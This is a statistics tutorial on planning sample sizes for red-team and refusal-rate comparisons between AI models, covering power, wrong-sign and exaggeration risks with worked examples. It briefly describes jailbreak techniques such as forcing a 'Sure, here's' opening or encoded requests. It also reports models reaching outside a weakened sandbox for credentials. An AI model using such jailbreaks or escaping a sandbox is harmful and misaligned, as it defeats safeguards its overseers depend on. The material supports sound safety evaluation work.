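# Planning sample sizes for red-team and refusal-rate studies with prospective design analysis

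## What these studies measure and what a design analysis adds

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out whether it will produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. With a language model, the attack is usually text. A tester might ask directly for instructions to make a drug, or use a jailbreak, which alters the prompt to get past the model's safety training. Some jailbreaks tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's", and others write the request in an encoding that most people can't read.

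Early red teamers mostly searched for weak spots, and a single bad reply was worth reporting. Testers now also measure the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how this rate has become routine evidence for claims that one system is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has worked. A refusal-rate study similarly measures how often a model declines a request.

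Both kinds of study estimate a percentage from a limited number of tries, and prospective design analysis is a method for choosing how many to run. Before collecting any data, the planner makes a realistic guess at the difference between two models. The planner then estimates how often a study of a given size would detect that difference, how often it would get the direction wrong, and how much it would overstate the difference.

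### Attempts, judges and rates

An attempt is one try at getting a harmful output from a model, scored as success or failure. It is often a single prompt and reply, but it can be much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated test in which an attacking model pursues one goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. It may call the target up to 400 times and can go back at any point to try another approach. The whole session counts as one attempt because it ends in one success or failure.

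The judge decides whether an output counts as harmful or as a refusal. It may be a person, a second language model, or a rule that searches the reply for certain phrases. The harm rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that produce a harmful output under a stated attack set, judge and sampling method. The sampling method covers the settings that control how the model selects words and how many replies the tester draws.

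The conditions in that definition matter because a harm rate depends on more than the model. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively. The test flagged many replies about illegal substances that actively discouraged drug use, because they contained procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have produced a lower harm rate from the same replies.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request. Developers usually want a model to refuse harmful requests, but refusing a harmless one is a fault. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Developers track it alongside the harm rate because a model that declined every request would be useless despite having a harm rate of zero.

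In a before-and-after comparison, the tester gives the same requests to an old and a new model, scores both with the same judge, and subtracts one rate from the other. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and the release before it, Claude Opus 5, are an example. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic publishes the share of harmless responses to harmful requests, so the harm rates below are 100% minus that share.

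| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, model on its own | 3.66% | 5.33% |
| Harm rate, with the consumer site's standing instructions | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Over-refusal rate, model on its own | 0.09% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate, with the consumer site's standing instructions | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The newer model did 1.67 percentage points worse on harmful requests on its own, but about one point better with the system prompt that Anthropic adds on its consumer site. Most major releases now come with comparisons like this one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower rate of harmless responses for that model than for Opus 5. It also reported a slightly lower result on election integrity, but described that difference as within the margin of error.

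The effect size is the *true* difference in a rate between two models, which no study observes directly. Effect sizes here are in percentage points, so a fall from 2% to 1.5% is an effect of 0.5 points, even though it removes a quarter of the harmful outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the gap between observed and true differences with an invented case in which one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of attacks and another in 40%. The first jailbreak certainly did better in those particular attacks, but the claim that it is better in general is an inference, like the one doctors make when they apply the survival rates in a clinical trial to patients who never took part. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the two rates measure the same thing, but even perfectly measured rates would carry some error from chance.

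### Chance in the counts

If a model's true harm rate is exactly 10% and a tester makes 100 independent attempts, the expected number of harmful outputs is ten, but the actual count will often differ. It would fall from 7 to 13 in about three out of four such studies. A tester who saw 7 one week and 13 the next might well conclude that the model had got worse, even though it hadn't changed.

This is sampling error. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value due to sampling alone, and in this example it is 3 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many attempts.

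A comparison of two models includes sampling error from both. If each model had a true harm rate of 10% and faced 100 attempts, their counts of harmful outputs would differ by five or more in over a quarter of studies. So a drop from ten harmful outputs to five after a training change is weak evidence that the training had any effect.

Researchers commonly deal with this by testing whether a difference is statistically significant. Under the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if two models with the same true rate would show a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction. To be significant in such a test, the observed difference has to be about twice its standard error (more exactly, 1.96 times). The smallest observed difference that meets this threshold in a given design is called the critical effect size. "Significantly" also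 has a looser everyday meaning, so when OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader needs the counts to know whether the difference is also statistically significant.

Now suppose the training change halves the true harm rate, from 10% to 5%. With 100 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, which puts the critical effect size at a little over 7 points. Power is the probability that a study gives a statistically significant result if the assumed effect is real. Here it is about 27%, so nearly three in four such studies would fail to detect the change.

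The true effect is 5 points, but an observed difference must be at least about 7 points to be significant. The minority of studies that did detect the effect would therefore all overstate the benefit of the new training, even if the testers made no mistakes. From a power of 27%, a planner can tell that the study will probably miss the effect, but not how misleading a significant result would be.

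### How design analysis goes beyond power

In *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*, Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000) objected that classical testing uses a true difference of exactly zero as its reference point, which makes no sense in many applications. Two models with different training, for instance, will hardly ever have exactly equal harm rates. Gelman and Tuerlinckx proposed that a comparison should end in one of three conclusions: the first quantity is larger, the second is larger, or the data support no confident claim. The error to worry about is then a confident claim in the wrong direction, which they called a Type S (sign) error. They found that among claims based on classical tests, the Type S error rate can reach 50%, which is no better than guessing the direction at random.

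Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommended judging study designs by computing two quantities alongside power. Type S risk is the probability that a statistically significant result has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average size of statistically significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. Design analysis refers to all three calculations. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two added quantities do not help researchers plan studies.

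A 2007 paper by Kanazawa on parents' attractiveness and the sex of their children first prompted the method. It used a survey of 2,972 people whom interviewers had rated for attractiveness and who later had children. Among the first-born children of the most attractive parents, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points and was statistically significant.

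Gelman and Carlin used the literature on human births to judge how large a difference was plausible. Known influences such as parental age, birth order and season shift the proportion of girls by amounts ranging from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points, and even poverty and famine shift it by no more than about 3. They judged that any real effect of attractiveness would be well under 1 point. Then they asked what estimates a study with a standard error of 3.3 points would produce if the true difference were 1 point, which they considered generous, or smaller.

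| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 6% | 19% | 8 times |
| 0.3 points | 5% | 40% | 25 times |
| 0.1 points | 5% | 46% | 77 times |

The mechanism is the same as in the example of the two models. With this standard error, an estimate has to reach about 6.5 points to be significant, so when the true difference is 1 point, only a large chance error can make the result significant, and that error can go in either direction. Of 100 such studies, about five would report significantly more girls and about one would report significantly fewer. The 19% is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. The published figure of 8 points was therefore close to worthless as an estimate, even though its authorship, sample and arithmetic gave no obvious reason to doubt it.

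The sample of nearly 3,000 respondents was too small for this effect, though it is not small by the standards of psychology. Gelman and Carlin calculated that properly studying a difference of 0.1 points would require more than 500,000 parents in each group. Gelman (2025), in *A science journalist sent me an email*, made the same complaint about a newer claim on sex ratios and added that when effects are this tiny, even small problems in the data will swamp them.

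*Assessing Type S and Type M Errors*, a tutorial from the University of Virginia Library, shows how much the results of a design analysis depend on the effect size that the planner assumes. Its example is an experiment on whether chewing gum improves test scores, with 100 students who chew gum and 100 who do not. If gum adds 5 points to the average score, the experiment has 80% power, the level that funders and reviewers in public health conventionally ask for, but few people would believe in an effect that large. With the same design, if gum adds half a point, power falls to about 6%, and a significant result has the wrong sign about one time in five and overstates the effect roughly eightfold.

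The method therefore depends critically on the plausible effect size, which is the effect size that evidence from outside the planned study makes credible. Planners often use the smallest effect of interest instead, which is the smallest difference that would matter for a decision, whether or not it is likely. The two can differ greatly. Gelman and Carlin imagine someone who considers a sex-ratio difference important only if it is at least 5 points. That may be a sensible view, but a study designed around 5 points would be far too small for the differences that actually occur.

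A researcher can run a design analysis before or after collecting data. A prospective analysis is done before, when the number of observations can still be changed. A retrospective analysis assesses how far to trust a finished study's result, as Gelman and Carlin did with the sex ratios. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, stress that the arithmetic is identical and that in both cases the effect size must come from theory, earlier literature or expert knowledge, not from the study's own result. If Kanazawa had assumed a true effect of 8 points because the data showed 8 points, the study would have appeared to have a power of about 68%, which looks respectable. Using the observed effect this way will always make a noisy study that reaches significance seem adequate, because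 only a large estimate could have reached significance.

There is some evidence that such exaggeration is common. Altoè and colleagues cite a large replication project in psychology in which the original studies reported an average effect of 0.403 on a standardised scale and the replications an average of 0.197. They attribute part of the shrinkage to small original samples, though other practices in the field also contributed. A retrospective analysis can flag such results but cannot repair them. Altoè and colleagues cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1938 remark that consulting a statistician after an experiment is often just asking for a post-mortem.

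### A cut from 2% to 1.5%

Suppose a developer can still choose the sample size. Under a fixed set of attacks and a fixed judge, the current model gives harmful output in 2% of attempts. The developer has changed the safety training, and evidence from elsewhere makes it plausible that the change cuts this rate to 1.5%. The plausible effect size is therefore 0.5 percentage points, which over a million such attempts would mean 15,000 harmful outputs instead of 20,000.

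The team proposes to make 500 attempts on each model and compare the two harm rates with a two-sided 5% test, aiming for 80% power. A sample of 500 is within the range of published red teaming. For Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions in one test, while two other outside groups, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, each sent more than 6,500 requests or prompts. But those groups were looking for weaknesses in one model's safeguards, and a sample size that suits that purpose may not suit a comparison of two rates.

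If the developer's guess is right, 500 attempts will on average yield ten harmful outputs from the old model and seven or eight from the new one. An error of sign would lead the team to conclude that the new training had made the model more dangerous, and they might discard a safeguard that works. An exaggerated estimate could lead them to believe the training protects far more than it does, and perhaps to relax some other safeguard as a result. Whether 500 attempts per model are enough to detect the difference depends on how the expected gap of two or three harmful outputs compares with the chance variation in both counts.

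## Choosing a plausible effect size

The expected gap of two or three harmful outputs comes from assuming that the new training cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1.5%. If the developer had assumed a cut to 1%, the expected gap in 500 attempts would be five, and the same study would seem far better able to detect the difference. The number of attempts a study needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect size, so a planner who assumes twice the true effect will run only about a quarter of the attempts required.

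Gelman and Carlin recommend thinking of the true effect as the difference that an infinitely large sample would show. To use that definition, a planner has to fix the test conditions, including which attacks to use. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier work in which automated attacks that gave a model a persona raised its rate of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.5%. Since a new attack can move a harm rate by tens of points without any change to the model, evidence from the planned attack set is much more useful for choosing an effect size than evidence from a different set.

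### Earlier versions under the same test

The best evidence is usually a developer's own record of earlier versions of the model, scored on the same attacks by the same judge. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, recommends basing a plan on a previous study only if that study closely resembles the planned one, has a low risk of bias, and is large enough to give a fairly accurate estimate. An internal record can meet all three conditions if the developer runs the same large test on every version and keeps all the results, including unflattering ones.

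Andrew Gelman describes a similar situation in a reply to Lakens's (2025) blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. His example is a company that runs A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. If the company has run many such tests and expects the next effect to be comparable, it can reuse the earlier design without a formal calculation. Otherwise, Gelman wants a design analysis before any study.

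Two releases usually differ in several ways, so the difference between them may be a poor guide to the effect of a single training change. A new release can also do worse than the previous one in some areas. Anthropic found that, in long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled requests about tracking and surveillance, and about influence operations, worse. Anthropic also called the safety results mixed for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, compared with Mythos 5. Planners who consider only successful rounds of training will expect too large an effect from the next one.

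The record also contains sampling error. If two identical versions had a harm rate of 2% and were tested on 2,000 attempts each, their observed rates would typically differ by about 0.4 points. So a history of 0.4-point changes at that sample size would not be evidence that training had changed the harm rate.

### Published changes in harm rates

An outside tester may have no such record and will have to rely on published before-and-after results, which vary widely even within one test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often Anthropic's models reached outside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine an AI agent. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for the test. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for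 Mythos 5. The test measured the models' own conduct rather than their response to an attacker, but the same arithmetic applies because each run has a yes-or-no outcome.

The table lists these figures alongside the changes between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The last column gives the number of attempts per model that a new study would need to detect the difference, assuming the published rates are the true rates.

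| Comparison | Rates | Change in points | Relative change | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, sandbox test | 39% and 3.1% | −35.9 | −92% | about 20 |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, with the consumer site's instructions | 1.46% and 0.47% | −0.99 | −68% | 1,500 |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, model on its own | 3.66% and 5.33% | +1.67 | +46% | 2,400 |
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, sandbox test | 3.3% and 3.1% | −0.2 | −6% | 120,000 |

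Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that the new model has a lower tendency to escape. That description fits both sandbox comparisons, but one needs about 6,000 times as many runs as the other. Anyone planning a study from a headline like this has to find out which older model the writer meant.

A fall of 36 points was possible only because Mythos 5 started at 39%. A model that gives harmful output in 2% of attempts can improve by 2 points at most. The fall also reflects at least two rounds of changes, because Mythos 5.1, which is not in the table, came between the two Mythos models that are. For a developer whose model is already at 2%, the comparisons that started from low rates are more relevant, though those also involve whole new models.

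### Why single published results overstate effects

Researchers are more likely to publish statistically significant results, so the exaggeration in those results carries over into the literature. Altoè and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of two treatments for a cognitive ability, with 31 people in each group. The trial finds a difference of 0.90 on a standardised scale, which is large for psychology. If the true difference is 0.25, a trial of this size has only 16% power, and its significant results will on average be about 2.6 times the true difference. A team that planned a second trial to detect a difference of 0.90 would also make it far too small.

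In an example from Lakens, a published result taken at face value implies that a new study needs 17 people in each of three groups. Correcting the result with a method that assumes journals publish only significant results raises this to 73 per group. The correction depends on that assumption, so the larger number is more conservative but not necessarily more accurate.

A simpler way to be cautious is to reduce the effect size found in the literature. In another of Altoè and colleagues' invented examples, researchers reduce a typical effect of 0.30 to 0.25 to allow for publication bias, which raises the required sample from about 175 to 252 people per group. Another simple approach, safeguard power, uses the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the published estimate. For example, if a published comparison with 5,000 attempts per model found a fall from 2% to 1.2%, the planner would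 use a fall of about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8.

It also helps to compare a published effect with a well-understood one. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study which estimated that air pollution from a policy in part of China had shortened lives by 5.5 years, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.2 years. Heavy smoking, by comparison, shortens lives by about 8 years. They considered most of the interval implausible and advised anyone planning a follow-up to assume a much smaller effect. A red teamer could similarly check whether the claimed improvement from a small change in training data is about as large as the improvement a developer usually gets from a whole new release.

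### Expert estimates

Where neither kind of record exists, the planner can ask people who know the model and the attacks. Those who know most are often the people who designed the new training, and they have reasons to be optimistic. Gelman and Carlin point out that researchers tend to feel positive about their own hypotheses, and that assuming a large effect raises the calculated power. Some researchers adjust the assumed effect until it justifies the sample they can collect, a habit known as the "sample size samba".

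A planner can ask an expert for the reasoning behind a proposed effect size. Altoè and colleagues borrow a distinction between weak theories, which predict only that two things are related, and strong theories, which predict how closely. "The new training should make the model safer" is a weak theory. An expert with a stronger theory could say which attacks still succeed, what share of them the training addresses, and how often similar training has worked. Other people can then check each part. The planner should also ask for a range of effect sizes, and do so before anyone has calculated the sample sizes they imply.

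### Pilot runs

A pilot is a small trial run of the planned study. It is usually too small to measure the effect accurately, even though it uses the same models, attacks and judge as the main study.

Suppose the new training cuts the true harm rate from 2% to 1.5%, and the team runs a pilot of 500 attempts on each model. In nearly a quarter of such pilots, the new model would produce more harmful outputs than the old one.

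Suppose the team will run the full study only if the pilot shows a drop of at least 1 percentage point, because it can't afford the larger study that a smaller effect would require. About three in ten pilots would meet that threshold, and their average drop would be about 1.4 points, nearly three times the true effect. If the team then planned the full study around a fall from 2% to 0.6%, it would run about 1,000 attempts per model and have only a 14% chance of detecting the true effect.

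Lakens calls this follow-up bias. It arises even if the team publishes every pilot, because the team chooses which ones to pursue. His example is a three-group experiment with a medium-sized true effect. A small pilot can easily produce an estimate so low that the main study would need 957 participants, and the researchers may give up. If the pilot instead overestimates the effect, they go ahead with too few participants.

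Pilots are still useful for checking that the attacks run properly and the judge's decisions make sense, and for getting a rough baseline. With 500 attempts and a true harm rate of 2%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model at 2% from one at 10%. The expected size of the improvement should come from a source other than the pilot, and a planner with no credible source for it needs a different planning method.

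### Percentage points and percentages

The cut of 0.5 percentage points can also be stated as a 25% reduction, but a planner then needs the baseline harm rate to calculate the sample size. Detecting a 25% reduction takes about 900 attempts per model if the baseline is 20%, and about 110,000 if it is 0.2%.

Reports of results can be ambiguous about whether a change is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. Alotaibi and colleagues, who tested whether models gave answers unfaithful to a source text, write that their most exploitative prompts raised the attack success rate "by up to 7.9%" in question-answering tasks. From a baseline of 10%, that could mean a rise to 17.9% or to about 10.8%. A study would need about 300 attempts per model to detect the first and about 23,000 to detect the second. The phrase "up to" is another reason for caution, since the largest of many differences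 is probably partly due to chance.

A relative figure is hard to use without its baseline. According to Pogorelec, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. That would be a fall of 5.5 percentage points if the older model had blocked 10% of requests, but about 0.1 points if it had blocked 0.2%.

Relative cuts may carry over better from one test to another than absolute cuts. If new training stops one in four harmful outputs on a test where the harm rate starts at 2%, it could plausibly do the same on a harsher test where the rate starts at 8%, which would be a cut of 2 percentage points instead of 0.5. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but a harsher test may consist mostly of attacks that the training doesn't stop.

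### The likely effect or the smallest one that matters

All of these sources help a planner estimate the likely effect. Lakens generally prefers to plan around the smallest effect of interest, if researchers can specify one. Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so a study designed for an expected effect may have much less power than intended. Researchers can agree on the smallest effect of interest before the study and then know how likely the study is to detect an effect of that size.

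Gelman and Carlin object that the smallest effect of interest may be larger than any effect that really occurs, as in their sex-ratio example. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, whose authors include Lakens and Altoè, replies that this is not a problem, because a true effect smaller than the smallest effect of interest is too small to be worth detecting. Both sides agree that an estimate from a single previous study is a poor basis for a power calculation.

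Suppose the new safety training makes the model more expensive to run, and the developer would accept the cost only for a cut of at least 1 percentage point. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 attempts per model. If the true cut is 0.5 points, a study of that size will show a significant improvement only about a quarter of the time. On Lakens's view, these misses do no harm, because the developer would not pay for a 0.5-point cut.

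The significant results are more troubling because they would show an average cut of about 1 point, which is what the developer was hoping for. The developer would probably adopt the training, believing it had met the target. To guard against this, the developer could also test whether the data rule out a cut of 1 point or more. With 2,300 attempts per model and a true cut of 0.5 points, the data would rule out a cut that large in only about 36% of studies. In another 38%, the data would neither show an improvement nor rule out a cut of 1 point.

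The disagreement is partly about which question a study should answer. A team that plans with the plausible effect size can estimate what the study is likely to find and how far to trust a significant result. If the team wants to know whether it would notice an effect large enough to change its decision, it should plan with the smallest effect of interest. Exaggeration and errors of sign depend on the true effect size, so a design analysis has to use a plausible estimate of it.

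The smallest effect of interest is still worth writing down, because comparing it with the likely effect can show that a study is unnecessary. If the likely cut is 0.5 points and nothing below 1 point would change the decision, the existing evidence already suggests leaving the training out, and the team may not need a study. For a widely used model, the smallest effect of interest may well be below the likely effect, since even 0.2 points can mean many harmful outputs. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 attempts per model. A team that cannot run that many can still plan for the likely effect, as long as it doesn't treat a non-significant result as proof that the training made no useful difference.

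### Why 0.5 points

In the invented example, the developer has already put the model through three rounds of safety training and tested every version with 20,000 attempts, using the same attacks and the same judge. The harm rate fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, then to 2.7%, and then to 2%. The developer released all the versions, so the record leaves out no failed rounds. The standard error of each drop is about 0.2 percentage points or less.

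The average fall was just over 1 point, but another fall that large would remove more than half of the remaining harmful outputs, and the first round had far more to remove. As a share of the rate before each round, the three falls were 40%, 13% and 26%, which average about 26%. The same proportional fall from the current 2% rate would be about 0.5 points.

The developer's knowledge of the attacks also suggests a cut of about 25%. About half of the remaining harmful outputs come from role-play attacks, which the new training addresses, and earlier rounds stopped about half of the attacks they addressed. The published reductions from low baselines were 6% and 68%, so a 25% cut is not unusual, though comparisons between whole models are weak evidence about one training change.

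The main calculation should use a cut of 0.5 points. Assuming a full point would make 2,300 attempts per model look sufficient, but the last two rounds cut the rate by only 0.4 and 0.7 points. Three earlier rounds are not many, and the next one could easily cut the rate by less. Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of plausible effects, so the planner could repeat the calculations for cuts of 0.3 and 0.8 points.

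## Calculating power, Type S and Type M risk for two harm rates

For assumed harm rates of 2% and 1.5%, power, Type S risk and Type M risk can all be calculated from the true effect divided by the standard error of the difference. The formulas below assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Several paraphrases of one attack would break that assumption, and the plan would need to adjust for related attempts.

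### The standard error of the difference

An attempt either produces a harmful output or doesn't, so the harm rate also determines how much the results vary. For a harm rate p, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), and the standard error of the observed rate after n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for any language-model test with yes-or-no scores. A red teamer therefore needs only the two rates, without the separate estimate of variability that a blood pressure study would require.

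In a comparison of two models, the variances add up. If p₁ is the old model's harm rate, p₂ is the new model's, and each model faces n attempts, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

In the running example, the variance per attempt is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the old model and 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.0148 for the new one, for a total of 0.0344. Dividing by 500 attempts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points. The expected improvement of 0.5 points is therefore only 0.6 standard errors.

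### Power, wrong signs and exaggeration

If a team could run the same study thousands of times, the observed differences would form a bell curve centred on the true effect. Power is the share of those differences that lie more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, and so count as statistically significant. The Type S risk is the share of the significant differences that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant differences, ignoring sign, divided by the size of the true effect.

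In the formulas, d is the true effect divided by the standard error, taken as positive. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, and φ(x) is the height of its curve at x. Spreadsheets have functions for both.

- Power = Φ(d − 1.96) + Φ(−d − 1.96)
- Type S risk = Φ(−d − 1.96) / power
- Exaggeration ratio = [ φ(1.96 − d) + φ(1.96 + d) + d × (Φ(d − 1.96) − Φ(−d − 1.96)) ] / (d × power)

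Gelman and Carlin published the first two formulas and estimated the exaggeration ratio by simulating 10,000 studies. Lu, Qiu and Deng later derived an exact expression for the ratio in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*. The free R package *retrodesign*, available on CRAN, uses their results to calculate both kinds of error.

With 500 attempts per model, d is 0.603. The chance of a significant improvement is Φ(−1.357), or 8.7%, and the chance of a significant deterioration is Φ(−2.563), or 0.5%. Power is the sum, about 9.3%. Dividing 0.52% by 9.26% gives a Type S risk of 5.6%. For the exaggeration ratio, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.159, 0.015 and 0.050, which add up to 0.223 before rounding. Dividing that by 0.603 × 0.0926 gives a ratio of 4.0.

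If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 87 would find a significant improvement, five would find a significant increase in harm, and more than 900 would find nothing significant. The significant estimates would average about 2 percentage points, as large as the old model's harm rate. A team might get such an estimate from 15 harmful outputs by the old model and 5 by the new one, when the expected counts are 10 and 7 or 8.

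Because power, Type S risk and Type M risk all depend on d, a few benchmark values cover most situations. Gelman and Carlin give the power for true effects of 2.8, 2, 1 and 0.65 standard errors, and the other columns come from the formulas.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Type S risk | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | about 0.0001% | 1.1 |
| 2 | about 50% | less than 0.01% | 1.4 |
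| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 4.5% | 3.7 |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below roughly 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below roughly 10%. These figures hold for any unbiased estimate with a roughly normal distribution, whatever the subject of the study. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), which is about medical trials, likewise gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power. A reader who knows a study's power can therefore estimate how far to discount its significant results.

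### The number of attempts

The required sample size comes from the first benchmark. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% of studies to clear the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the running example, this is 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 attempts per model and 21,600 in total. The next table compares this with smaller studies.

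| Attempts per model | Expected harmful outputs, old and new | Standard error, points | Smallest significant difference, points | Power | Type S risk | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 and 7.5 | 0.83 | 1.63 | 9% | 6% | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 40 and 30 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 100 and 75 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 10,800 | 216 and 162 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 80% | about 0.0001% | 1.1 |

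Going from 500 to 2,000 attempts almost eliminates the risk of a wrong sign, but the study would still miss the improvement more than three times out of four. Its significant results would average about 1.05 points, so a team that accepted one would believe the training had removed half of the harmful outputs, when it had removed only a quarter. At 5,000 attempts, the smallest significant difference almost equals the true effect, so the study's chance of detecting the improvement is close to 50%.

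The requirement is high compared with common advice on language-model tests. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions under fairly typical conditions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The scores in Miller's example vary about three times as much as the harm results here, but the difference to detect in that example is six times as large, which cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of 36.

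A team with a fixed budget can use the same relationship in reverse to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with the desired power. With 500 attempts per model and a baseline harm rate of 2%, the new training would have to cut the rate to about 0.2%, a 90% reduction, for the study to have 80% power.

Design analysis can help interpret a null result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how language models' stored memories drift from one model to another, found a non-significant difference of 0.009 on its drift scale with 172 cases. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gave a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033, so detecting a difference of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many cases. The study concluded that it could not distinguish a small effect from no effect.

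Published formulas differ slightly in how they treat the two rates. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether emotional narratives sway language models' decisions, uses a common version that applies one average rate to both groups. That version adds only about four attempts per model in the running example.

Confusing the number of attempts per model with the total makes a much bigger difference. For a comparison with n = 14,618, *The Paradox of Robustness* gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.2 percentage points in one place and 1.6 in another. The formula gives 2.2 if the two groups split the 14,618 trials equally and 1.6 if each group has that many. A plan should always state whether n is the total or the number per group.

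### Attempts needed to detect a halving

A developer may hope to cut the harm rate by more than a quarter. The table shows how many attempts it takes to detect a halving from different starting rates.

| Fall in harm rate | Attempts per model | Expected harmful outputs, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
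| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

As the baseline rate falls, the number of attempts needed rises more than 200-fold, while the number of harmful outputs needed hardly changes. When harm is uncommon, the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs the testers collect. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 47 harmful outputs from the old model, and detecting a 25% cut takes about 220. Dividing the relevant figure by the baseline rate gives a quick estimate of the attempts needed per model. For a 25% cut from a baseline of 0.5%, this gives about 44,000.

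A more effective attack set can reduce the number of attempts a study needs. If the attacks succeed five times as often, the team needs about a fifth as many attempts to collect the same number of harmful outputs. This saving holds only if the training reduces harm by the same proportion under the stronger attacks.

### Where the normal approximation fails

All these formulas approximate the distribution of observed differences with a smooth bell curve. Harmful outputs are counted in whole numbers, so the approximation can be poor when the expected counts are small.

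Suppose a team makes 520 attempts on each model, and the true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so according to the formula, a significant result needs a drop of about 1.05 points, which is more than the baseline rate. Even if the new model produced no harmful outputs, the old one would have to produce at least six, while the expected number at its true rate is about five.

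The formula gives this study a power of 15%, but the actual power depends on which test the team uses. The usual significance test for two rates, the z-test, calculates the standard error from the observed counts instead of the assumed rates. If the old model produced four harmful outputs and the new one none, the z-test would give a significant p-value of 0.045. Four outputs are too few to justify calling the difference significant, because if the models were equally safe, each of the four would be about equally likely to come from either model, and all four would come from the same one about one time in eight.

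Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined this problem by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve.) With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did so even less often with fewer questions. When a model has no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

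Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the approximation is safe. Their simulations drew the true rates evenly from between 0 and 100%, so most were far from the 1% or 2% that matters here. For low harm rates, the expected number of harmful outputs is a better guide than the number of attempts. A study with 520 attempts is still too small for the approximation if it yields five harmful outputs from one model and two or three from the other.

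### Simulation with an exact test

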